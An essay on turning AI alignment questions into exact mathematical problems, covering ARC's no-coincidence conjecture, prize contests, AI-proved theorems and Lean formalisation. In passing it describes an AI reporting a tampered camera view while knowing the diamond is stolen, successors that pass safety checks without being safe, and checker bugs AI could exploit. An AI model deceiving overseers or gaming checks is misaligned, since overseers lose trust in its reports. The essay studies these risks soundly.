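Neyman told complexity theorists that the conjecture was a much weaker version of the famous statement NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, believe the two classes differ.

"Does this circuit have property P?" is a question in coNP, since a single input that breaks the property proves a "no". It is also as hard as any question in coNP. Neyman shows this by taking an ordinary circuit D with one output bit and building a reversible circuit on three blocks of bits, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z if D outputs 0. It therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post's footnote has this the wrong way round.) If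 V never accepted a circuit without the property, its advice strings would be short proofs for every question in coNP, and NP would equal coNP.

The conjecture requires less, because V only has to detect structure that *could* give a circuit the property. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that does too, so we expect one such case, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind therefore have property P with nothing else to explain it, and V has to accept them. The advice that the first n bits never change must then be enough, even though it will also make V accept circuits that lack the property. Circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged are a tiny fraction of random circuits, so these mistakes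 fit within the 1% that the conjecture allows.

If V exists, it would be a kind of proof checker for arguments that fall short of proof, which ARC had been trying to formalise for some time. Neyman also thought theorists would be interested in ARC's reason for believing the conjecture, which is much like the reason people believe the digits of π are evenly spread.

### A conjecture that may have no accessible answer

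The conjecture would be very hard to disprove. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up by a reader outside ARC, points out that if NP = coNP, then a suitable V exists. A proof that no such V exists would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

Neyman suspected that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. He still thought that people might find a specific V that probably works.

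The conjecture is exact, and competent strangers would agree on what counts as a proof. In practice, though, they are more likely to be judging how plausible a proposed V is. I think this makes the conjecture a poor target for a prize, because the organisers might never see an answer they could confidently pay for.

### What ARC's research has to do with it

A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a network with random settings, which is a surprising property of a very large circuit. ARC wants to find explanations of such properties that cover the whole network. It would accept an explanation as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use it to estimate things like how often the network will do something catastrophic.

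The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. An explanation reveals that the conditions are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Estimating that chance only by running the network would take about 10^18 runs. With the explanation, each condition's chance can be estimated separately, which takes about three million runs in total.

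ARC's approach can work only if there are reasons for networks' behavior that someone could write down. ARC believes such explanations exist because of the no-coincidence principle, an intuition that some of the researchers it talked to did not share. Neyman wrote the conjecture partly to explain ARC's belief more concretely. He said that if it proved false, ARC might lose faith in its approach and change direction. He also admitted that the formal statement might not match the belief, and guessed that the statement was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

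### Who responded

Much of the early discussion was about whether the principle is plausible. One LessWrong reader argued that many mathematical facts have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true", and that Gödel's results on the length of proofs guarantee this. ARC replied with a counting argument: 1,024 possibilities can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should come true for no reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect among all statements of similar length, which is why property P had to be so extreme. The reader was not convinced. ARC had also sampled small reversible circuits with property P and found that the structure responsible was obvious at a glance, though this is little evidence about large ones.

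*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* added a theorem that shows, under an extra assumption, how to make V accept fewer circuits that lack property P.

1. Translate the circuit C into a second circuit that has property P unless C is one of V's mistakes.
2. Accept C only if V accepts both circuits, each with suitable advice.
3. A circuit that really has property P passes both checks. A mistake produces a second circuit without the property, which V has a chance to reject.

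The extra assumption is that each such translation exposes at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If so, repeating the process can bring the 99% as close as you like to the limit set by the circuits that really have the property, although the advice and running time may grow very quickly. ARC found the stronger conjecture plausible but saw no clear reason to believe the assumption. It also did not become less confident in the original conjecture, which the post's writer was inclined to think false.

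*refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, records attempts to break several versions of the principle. The writer expected the principle to fail in general but to hold for many "squishy" systems for dumb reasons. However, the writer later marked some of the attempts as not counting.

The most substantial response came from John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson at the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson is a well-known complexity theorist, the kind of reader ARC had hoped for. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), he and Dunbar looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a coincidence among the outputs might not be surprising.

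Whether a network is suitable depends on its activation function, the function that each artificial neuron applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out how the correlation between two inputs changes from one layer to the next. With the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. In a deep network the correlation approaches 1, so the network treats every input nearly the same. The correlation shrinks toward zero only if the function is not a straight line through the origin and its output averages zero when its input follows a standard bell curve. Tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU if you subtract about 0.4 from its output. For networks like these, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence, that no input from a chosen set makes all the outputs negative.

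The conjecture did bring in an outside expert, who adapted it to the systems that ARC cares about. It gave Dunbar and Aaronson a precise problem to work on, but they also acknowledge a grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, that paid for their work on complexity theory and AI alignment. They do not prove their version of the conjecture or propose a V for it.

By the time the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the conjecture, it had not worked on it directly for a while. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer still counts the search for structure behind strange behaviour among the oldest parts of ARC's agenda. He writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good examples would be a serious warning sign.

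### The complexity results of October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be true. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a paper from OpenAI both give faster methods.

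A faster method for 3-SAT doesn't help with property P, even though P is about whether some input exists. To turn a question about Neyman's circuits into a 3-SAT formula, you need variables for the bits passing between gates, and there are about n³ gates. The new running time is less than exponential in the number of variables, but with that many variables it is still far longer than trying all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes the same point about other problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, where the translation into 3-SAT also creates too many variables.

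The conjecture also asks for short advice that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, not a fast search. The refutation leaves open whether NP equals coNP, so it does not settle anything about V. It may make people generally less confident in hardness assumptions whose only support is that they have gone unrefuted for a long time.

### Prizes for loose and exact questions

In January 2022, before it published the conjecture, ARC offered prize money for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when the people questioning it cannot check. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. Entrants had to propose a way of training the AI to say so, and ARC would look for a case where that training produced an AI that described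 what the camera showed instead.

The question was easy to understand, but nobody had defined "what the AI knows". An entry succeeded only if ARC could not think of a convincing counterexample. ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 entries $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries. Some contained counterexamples or tricks new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and none solved the problem.

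In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two precise questions about square matrices (tables of numbers). In the first, you know m entries of an n-by-n matrix, including the whole diagonal, and must decide whether the rest can be filled in to make the matrix positive semidefinite, a standard condition that every table of covariances meets. ARC wanted a method that ran in roughly n times m steps, or a proof, under any accepted hardness assumption, that none exists. For the second question, ARC wanted an equally fast way to find a positive semidefinite matrix that matches certain entries of the product of a given matrix and its transpose.

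A mathematician could work on either question without knowing anything about AI. Nobody fully solved either one, and ARC closed the contest that December with a few small awards for partial progress. One went to the computer scientist Elad Hazan, who had solved a related problem and pointed ARC to the paper. Another went to Shalev Ben-David, who reduced one of the questions to calculating a known quantity. ARC mainly concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution.

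The loose question attracted many more entries, while the exact ones attracted a few contributions that specialists were well placed to make. Researchers can use a pointer to the right paper immediately, and it is mildly informative when specialists offer no easy answer. ARC, by contrast, had to read 197 proposals to find the new ideas. The comparison isn't a fair test of precision, because the first contest offered far more money and anyone could enter it after reading one report. ARC also probably couldn't have stated the first question exactly, and waiting for a definition of what an AI knows would have meant holding no contest in 2022.

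John Wentworth and David Lorell have offered smaller sums for exact questions about "natural latents", their attempt to define the concepts that different minds would share. A natural latent of two observations is, roughly, a third variable that explains everything the two have in common and that you could learn about equally well from either one alone. In 2025 they offered $500 for settling whether two observations that have an approximate natural latent must also have one whose value each observation alone almost completely determines.

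The main contribution from readers that Wentworth and Lorell have described to this work was a correction. They had published a proof of a result about natural latents that August, and about two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that it was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell then proved a similar result using a different measure of approximation. As with the proofs about Garrabrant's topology question, the exact statement made the error possible to find, but finding it took readers who already knew the subject.

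The UK AI Security Institute took another approach with its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. It published lists of research questions in fields including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and asked researchers to propose projects. The grants fund promising plans rather than finished answers. That suits questions like the no-coincidence conjecture, where a research group might spend a year on a useful special case without winning any prize. For the same reason, the number of applications indicates how many people want to work on the questions, but not whether they can answer them.

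### A contest that anyone can score

By late 2025 ARC had a target, the matching sampling principle, that was more practical than the conjecture. You can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results, and the error shrinks as you do more runs. The principle is that for every type of network there is a method that works from the network's structure, takes no longer than the runs would, and has an average error at least as small.

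ARC had to fix this statement as well. The first version gave the method an explanation of the network as advice, and the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore required the method to answer randomly selected questions about the network, too many for the advice to list.

The word "mechanistic" in the principle is still undefined. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses it to require that the method never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred that you try. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic method with a default estimate of 0 and no other information would give 100/2^n, because it would count only the outputs already checked. ARC concedes that the statement is not fully formal, but considers it formal enough to guide research.

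The question of whether a method beats sampling has also been easier to share, because ARC can ask it about one particular kind of network and check the answer by experiment or proof. Winer suggests giving different cases to academics in different fields, each of whom already understands some class of functions well. ARC's own researchers have methods for several random problems, including networks with random weights.

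In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the case of random networks into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict each neuron's average activation when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

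The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that from 18 June the networks would have 32 layers and the compute budget would be four times as large, with another $50,000 in prizes. In both rounds, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, which gives entrants a known baseline to beat.

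Partial success on this question has value, unlike on the no-coincidence conjecture. Someone who reduces the error by 5% has made measurable progress and doesn't have to persuade anyone at ARC of it. One early entrant to the contest found that an automatic check was rejecting entries well below the official computing limit, and the organisers fixed the check. Another later published a record of 69 failed approaches to the Phase 1 problem, with the measurements that led to abandoning each one.

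But the rules leave out the requirement that the method be mechanistic. Entrants may use random sampling, analysis of the weights, or any mixture of the two, so a very efficient sampler could win without explaining anything about the network. ARC has partly allowed for this by setting aside some of the Phase 1 money for a separate algorithmic contribution prize, as the contest blog post *predicting a network without running* describes. To award that prize, ARC has to read and judge the entrants' technical write-ups.

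## If AI can prove theorems, is stating the problem what remains?

In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of its two matrix questions, and nobody fully solved either one. An AI system can now settle some open problems for less than that. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each took a single prompt to a single AI agent.

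OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times more, or between $1,000 and $11,000. The estimate for an earlier batch is similar. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's figure of about $2,000 for finding solutions to all ten.

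In 2012 Muehlhauser budgeted $40,000, plus his own and Yudkowsky's time, to get the problems of friendly AI written down. The same amount would now pay for between 40 and 400 attempts at problems that somebody has already stated.

The October problems came from most areas of mathematics. The best-known results are about the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, and about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. These results are not about agents. Most entries in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda would have made poor prompts, because nobody has yet said what a correct answer would look like. Garrabrant's topology question and ARC's no-coincidence conjecture could each be stated in a prompt.

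### Public collections of stated problems

Google DeepMind started Formal Conjectures in 2025. It is a public collection of open problems written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its organisers want to test AI systems on the problems and find out which definitions are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. They also want to clarify what the conjectures mean, since writing a conjecture in Lean forces people to settle details that prose can leave vague. They accept short proofs of easier variants, partly because such proofs test the definitions.

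One contributor proposed adding a theorem by Terence Tao that had helped with a problem about runners on a circular track, then realised that people could propose an unlimited number of helpful theorems. Somebody has to write each one in Lean. The contributor suggested labelling such proposals so that volunteers could decide whether to spend time on them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a smaller collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. It had 50 problems in July 2026 and has since dropped one. Each comes with a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knew a solution when Epoch AI wrote the program. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square table with 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can check one in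 moments by comparing all the rows. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited a solution to three people and Claude.

Epoch AI's main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take so much work to write. Even so, it has withdrawn several problems. It dropped one about surfaces and another about knots because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. It dropped a third after losing confidence that there is a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. Experts had designed all three to be checkable, in fields where the definitions were settled.

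The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a third collection, a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 of them by August 2025, when he added a way for readers to comment. In the previous 20 months, 111 problems had changed from "open" to "solved", though some of the solutions were years old and only newly rediscovered.

These collections contain little about alignment. Epoch AI's overview page names eight problems, and seven of them concern objects such as curves, polynomials and matrices. The eighth is about electing a committee when each voter approves of some of the candidates. The problem is to determine whether there is always a committee that no group of voters would want to replace, if the group could fill only its proportional share of the seats. This property is close to what the Boston workshop participants wanted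 from a moral parliament, where a minority needs protection from the majority. But solving the problem doesn't require thinking about AI.

Garrabrant's question would suit Formal Conjectures, since Mathlib already defines topological spaces and continuous functions. Whoever wrote it in Lean would still have to decide when two policies count as close. Mathlib's standard choice is the compact-open topology. With that choice, if the space of agents is locally compact, as the line and the plane are, a continuous function from agents to policies amounts to a table whose entries vary continuously with the row and column together. For some spaces that aren't locally compact, requiring such a table is stricter than requiring a continuous function. Armstrong's theorem has already ruled out many of the locally compact spaces, where the two requirements agree, so the two versions of the question might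 have different answers.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In practice, software does the checking. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel itself and in other checkers. He has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The community used his checker in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

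The size of a formal proof can also make it hard to check. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. When Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, tried to check the code, his computer ran out of memory. He could not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

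None of this tells you what the theorem means. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things to check in a Lean proof:

- Lean accepts the proof.
- The proof contains no cheats, such as an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part.
- The formal statement matches the informal claim.

Software can do most of the work for the first two checks. For the third, somebody has to read the statement and know what it was supposed to mean. Tao is helping to run Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs, partly because readers who don't know Lean find these checks difficult.

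In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem. The example defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake does little harm to someone who wants a proof, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. It does more harm in an open problem, where a disproof also counts as an answer. An AI asked to prove or disprove this version of Fermat's theorem could give the three zeros as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the disproof.

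Errors in the other direction make a problem too easy, and one of these led to a celebrated solution. In late 2025, Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the Formal Conjectures version of an Erdős problem that had been open for almost thirty years. The problem starts with some different whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each and adding up the reciprocals gives a total, which for these numbers is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. If the total is at least 1, is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of distinct powers of the starting numbers?

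The version Aristotle proved counts 1 as a power of each number, and that makes a short argument possible.

1. List the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.
2. Let x be any entry larger than 1. The powers of 3 below x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6.
3. Together, all the entries below x therefore add up to at least x − 1.
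4. So if the entries below x can make every total from 0 up to their sum, adding x extends the range without leaving a gap. Starting from the three 1s, this reaches every whole number.

If the powers have to start at 3, 4 and 7, the sums in step 2 are smaller and the argument fails. Erdős and three colleagues had also asked this harder question in 1996, and Aristotle's proof does not address it. Lean correctly accepted the proof of the easy version, which had been added to the collection under the name of a famous open problem.

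The October release has a milder version of the same problem. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with code at 290, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and this doesn't make the paper wrong, but it means that "the proof is checked in Lean" can refer to a different theorem from the one in the title.

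The difficulty of checking a statement depends mostly on how much of it rests on definitions people already trust. Leech and colleagues point out that the strongest result on the zeta function in the October release has a nine-line statement and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. That leaves little room for error. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. Alignment is in a worse position, because geometers at least agree on the definitions that still need to be written in Lean. Mathlib has no definition of an agent's goals, and researchers would disagree about what it should be.

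### Alignment's open problems in Lean

In 2026 a longtime LessWrong member tried to supply the missing statements. They collected the field's research agendas, sorted them under eleven open problems, and worked with an AI model called Fable to reduce each problem to a proposition that could be true or false. The list included old problems, such as corrigibility and tiling, and newer ones, such as a successor that learns to pass every safety check without being safe.

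Some of this was useful even without Lean. For example, the member had to split corrigibility into two questions, whether people can correct a system through an approved channel and whether that channel controls the whole system. The channel might work while some other part of the system ignores the corrections. People can easily confuse the two questions when they discuss corrigibility in general terms.

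The Lean code was less convincing because most of the main propositions appear in it as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One states that if a system has "correction integrity", it "preserves the correction operator". Lean can derive what follows from this axiom, but it does not check whether the axiom is true or whether the two phrases mean what a reader would assume. The member said the axioms were hypotheses for people to examine, and asked how to present them better.

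One reader examined the Lean code about debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. In the code, a claim consists of basic facts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The code proves that the true side wins if the judge is right about every basic fact and both sides play perfectly. The reader objected that a judge who knows every basic fact can work out the whole claim without any debaters. The code did not rederive Irving's result, which is interesting because his judge has limited time and can still reach correct answers to questions that would take far too long to work through alone.

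Another theorem in the code had a name suggesting that debate can select the truth even when nobody has protected the channel for correcting the judge. According to the reader, it was a trivial inequality between whole numbers, with variable names taken from debate. A small example shows how this can happen.

```
structure Debate where
  judgeSkill : Nat
  deception : Nat

def TruthWins (d : Debate) : Prop := d.judgeSkill > 0

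def OversightHolds (d : Debate) : Prop :=
  d.deception < d.judgeSkill

theorem truth_can_win_while_oversight_fails :
    ∃ d : Debate, TruthWins d ∧ ¬ OversightHolds d :=
  ⟨⟨1, 1⟩, by simp [TruthWins, OversightHolds]⟩
```

In this theorem, a "debate" is just a pair of whole numbers, a and b, although the theorem's name sounds like a warning about AI oversight. "Truth wins" means that a is greater than 0, and "oversight holds" means that b is smaller than a. The theorem is therefore that there are whole numbers a and b with a greater than 0 and b at least as large as a. The proof uses 1 for both, and it would work just as well if a and b counted a bakery's loaves and customers.

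Lean's checking doesn't depend on what the names mean in English, so one way to test a statement like this is to replace every suggestive name with a letter, write out the definitions in full, and see whether anything is left that you didn't already know. Christiano's reflection principle would pass this test, because the conditions on P are demanding whatever you call it, but the debate example fails.

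The LessWrong member accepted the criticism that the theorem's name was misleading and that the result about a judge who knows every fact did not address an important question for alignment. They still thought a specific example of a mistaken judge was enough to refute the claim that debate certifies the truth, which is correct, but few people would have doubted it. The reader agreed that real reductions of alignment problems to exact propositions could be important and deserved more attention, but doubted that this method was producing any.

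### Pointing mathematicians at alignment

In July 2026, a mathematician described on LessWrong how colleagues were reacting to the year's results. Amateurs were successfully using GPT to prove theorems that would once have made a career. Senior researchers were leaving for AI companies, some without having spent even five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. A year earlier, people had responded to explanations of that risk with incredulous stares, but now they also asked what they should do.

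The mathematician mainly hoped to persuade colleagues not to join the companies, and thought recruiting them to alignment research was much less likely to work. But several people replied about recruitment. One remembered MIRI telling people, around 2012 to 2014, that alignment was really a maths problem, and trying to divide it into pieces mathematicians would enjoy. MIRI had since mostly given up on finishing that agenda in time. The same person thought somebody should set out the problems that were still open in a form mathematicians could understand.

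Benson-Tilsen, who in 2014 had proved the theorem about search order and the two bills, was doubtful. He had been away from the field for a couple of years. He thought people who move from seeing alignment as programming to seeing it as mathematics need to take another step, because it is more of a conceptual problem about what minds are. He did not think anyone could feasibly point newcomers at the parts that matter. Few people seem inclined to keep a large question open for years while making progress on it. He admitted he might be deluded about this, and suggested that mathematicians might do more good by working on ways to increase human intelligence.

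His view is difficult to test, because if nobody can explain the important part of a problem to newcomers, nobody can tell from outside whether a newcomer has missed it. But his own theorem is a small example of what he described. Anyone who knew the logic could work on the exact question about the two bills, but the theorem does not answer the harder question of what it means to suppose that you take an action you will not take.

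Another reply was more specific. Its writer thought many of the problems were either badly defined or too hard. Problems about what arbitrary programs will do are usually too hard, because programs are so varied that little can be proved about them in general, and MIRI's work had relied on such problems from the start. Problems in decision theory are badly defined. Decision theory seems to require an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but no such situation exists to check a definition against, and even listing the properties a definition should have requires philosophical progress. The writer thought progress was still possible, but that somebody had to find versions of the problems that people could work on and that were still relevant to AI.

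Others thought mathematicians could start immediately, and recommended the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, and the work on mathematical foundations at ARIA, a British research funding agency. People in the thread disagreed about whether the parts of the subject that are ready for mathematicians are the ones that matter.

### Whether AI can write the statements too

AI is already good at putting a mathematician's own theorem into Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that he thinks any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Here the informal statement is already exact, and the mathematician reading the Lean version knows best what it should mean.

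AI can also write very long definitions. The company Axiom announced an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the formal statement would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove.

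This kind of evidence depends on knowing what the answer should be. Mathematicians already believed the classification, so a proof of it supports the definitions. Nobody knows whether an agent can trust a successor that learns separately, so a quick proof that it can would be just as likely to result from a bad definition as from a good design.

While writing an introduction to AI safety for colleagues, a mathematician in the July thread had gone further and used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas. The mathematician had just published them for others to work on and improve. AI can therefore supply many candidate problems. But Newsome's visiting fellows already had hundreds in 2010, and their difficulty was working out which ones needed solving.

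Choosing between questions may be harder for AI than answering them. The Washington Post (2026) reported in June that AI had not yet mastered this kind of judgement. The mathematician Lauren Williams told the newspaper that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that the question probably wouldn't be interesting. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. Both assessments predate the autumn results, so neither is a safe guide to what AI can do now. But inventing a definition, as Shannon and Kolmogorov had to do for themselves, is closer to building new theory than to applying a known technique.

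Cheap proofs do help people write problem statements. ARC discovered only gradually that V could satisfy an early version of its conjecture by running the circuit on a few inputs. Someone with a draft conjecture can now have an AI look for a trivial proof or counterexample before anyone else sees it, for perhaps a few hundred dollars. This search would very likely have exposed the easy version of Erdős's problem. It can't detect a statement that is difficult but irrelevant, because it would fail on that statement just as it would on a good problem.

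In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Similarly, a convenient but poor definition in alignment could spread and become hard to replace, since later theorems would depend on it and people would be reluctant to give those theorems up.

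## Does solving the formal problem help with the original worry?

Even if somebody proved, from definitions everyone accepts, that a certain kind of agent can trust its successors, it would be unclear what the proof implies about the machines companies build. People have doubted that connection since 2010, and MIRI's researchers answered at length.

### The missing steps

The LessWrong member who asked for tasks in 2010 argued that a research programme is only as strong as its weakest step. The steps after decision theory were missing, so the poster saw no reason to rank decision theory above any other basic science. The poster also thought that if somebody did fill in the later steps, academics would probably get interested and solve the problems anyway.

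Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, defended the work in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) without claiming to know the later steps. He applied the unlimited-computer test to a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Solomonoff induction could predict the machine's observations, but it treats each program as a black box, and nobody knows how to look inside a program and count the diamond in the world it models. Any AI with goals about the world, rather than about a score it receives, would have this problem.

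Soares wrote that the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Besides chess, he gave the example of probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but engineers use the theory to work out why a practical system fails. On this view, formal work removes confusion and can do so before anyone has a complete plan.

This reply relies on precedent, and the precedents Soares cites (Turing, Kolmogorov, Shannon) are all successes. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's agenda for the funder Open Philanthropy, looked for precedents in AI and found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. Soares agreed that AIXI had had limited influence, but thought that Bayesian ideas had helped machine learning in the way he had in mind.

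He also argued that testing alone can't make a powerful system safe. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits didn't use the capacitors and instead used the tracks on the board as a radio to pick up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would have missed this. The story shows that tests miss things, but it is weaker support for a theory of ideal reasoning, because the simulation would have lacked a fact about circuit boards.

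### Will an AI need logic?

One commenter on the announcement of the tiling agents paper asked why anyone would study mathematical logic rather than game theory, solid-state physics or neural networks, since humans are the most intelligent beings we know of and reason without it. Somebody replied that unless we understand reasoning, we won't know what we are building. The commenter answered that you can make a window shade without knowing how it blocks light, and added that China's economy keeps improving itself and has kept its "goal" of raising GDP.

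Yudkowsky gave a better answer to the window shade example in the October 2013 conversation that MIRI later published. You can test a shade in the light it has to block, but an AI that has chosen well 10,000 times in simulation faces a different situation once it acts in the real world. A statistical guarantee covers only situations like those in the simulation.

Dario Amodei, who was also there, asked why a learned visual system would make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put one in a friendly AI, provided people understood the learning algorithm. He wanted rigour in the parts that set policy or rewrite the system. He also said he had never had much hope that showing MIRI's results to a random AI project decades later would make it safe. The project would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start, so the results were always meant for a kind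 of project that might never exist.

Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". Real systems will use rules of thumb, but a rule of thumb that approximates something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either.

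A reviewer wrote that probabilistic reasoners would probably not have the trouble trusting themselves that proof-based agents have. Soares mostly agreed, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He called the logical paradox a symptom that MIRI was studying for insight into an underlying gap. That approach is reasonable, but it means that removing the symptom, as Fallenstein's κ does for some goals, would not be the important result.

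### Easy discoveries and toy problems

Some critics suspected that MIRI's researchers had drifted toward whatever they could prove. They expressed this most strongly in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, written soon after a decision theory workshop in September 2013. Muehlhauser listed ideas that appeared decades after the tools needed to develop them. I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1959, but no professional philosopher analysed the claim until 2010. Christiano's probabilistic logic appeared in 2013 and built on ideas from the 1940s. Muehlhauser concluded that people who care about neglected questions shouldn't assume that progress will be hard.

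Steinhardt disagreed. In his own research, he had found that somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he came up with, even the clever ones. He guessed that in machine learning the easy uses of a new tool run out within about five years. He therefore thought that MIRI's easy results needed another explanation, and that MIRI misunderstood the context of its own research. The work on FairBot and similar programs studied a form of decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else used, so new theorems were bound to be easy to find. He compared this to his high school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties.

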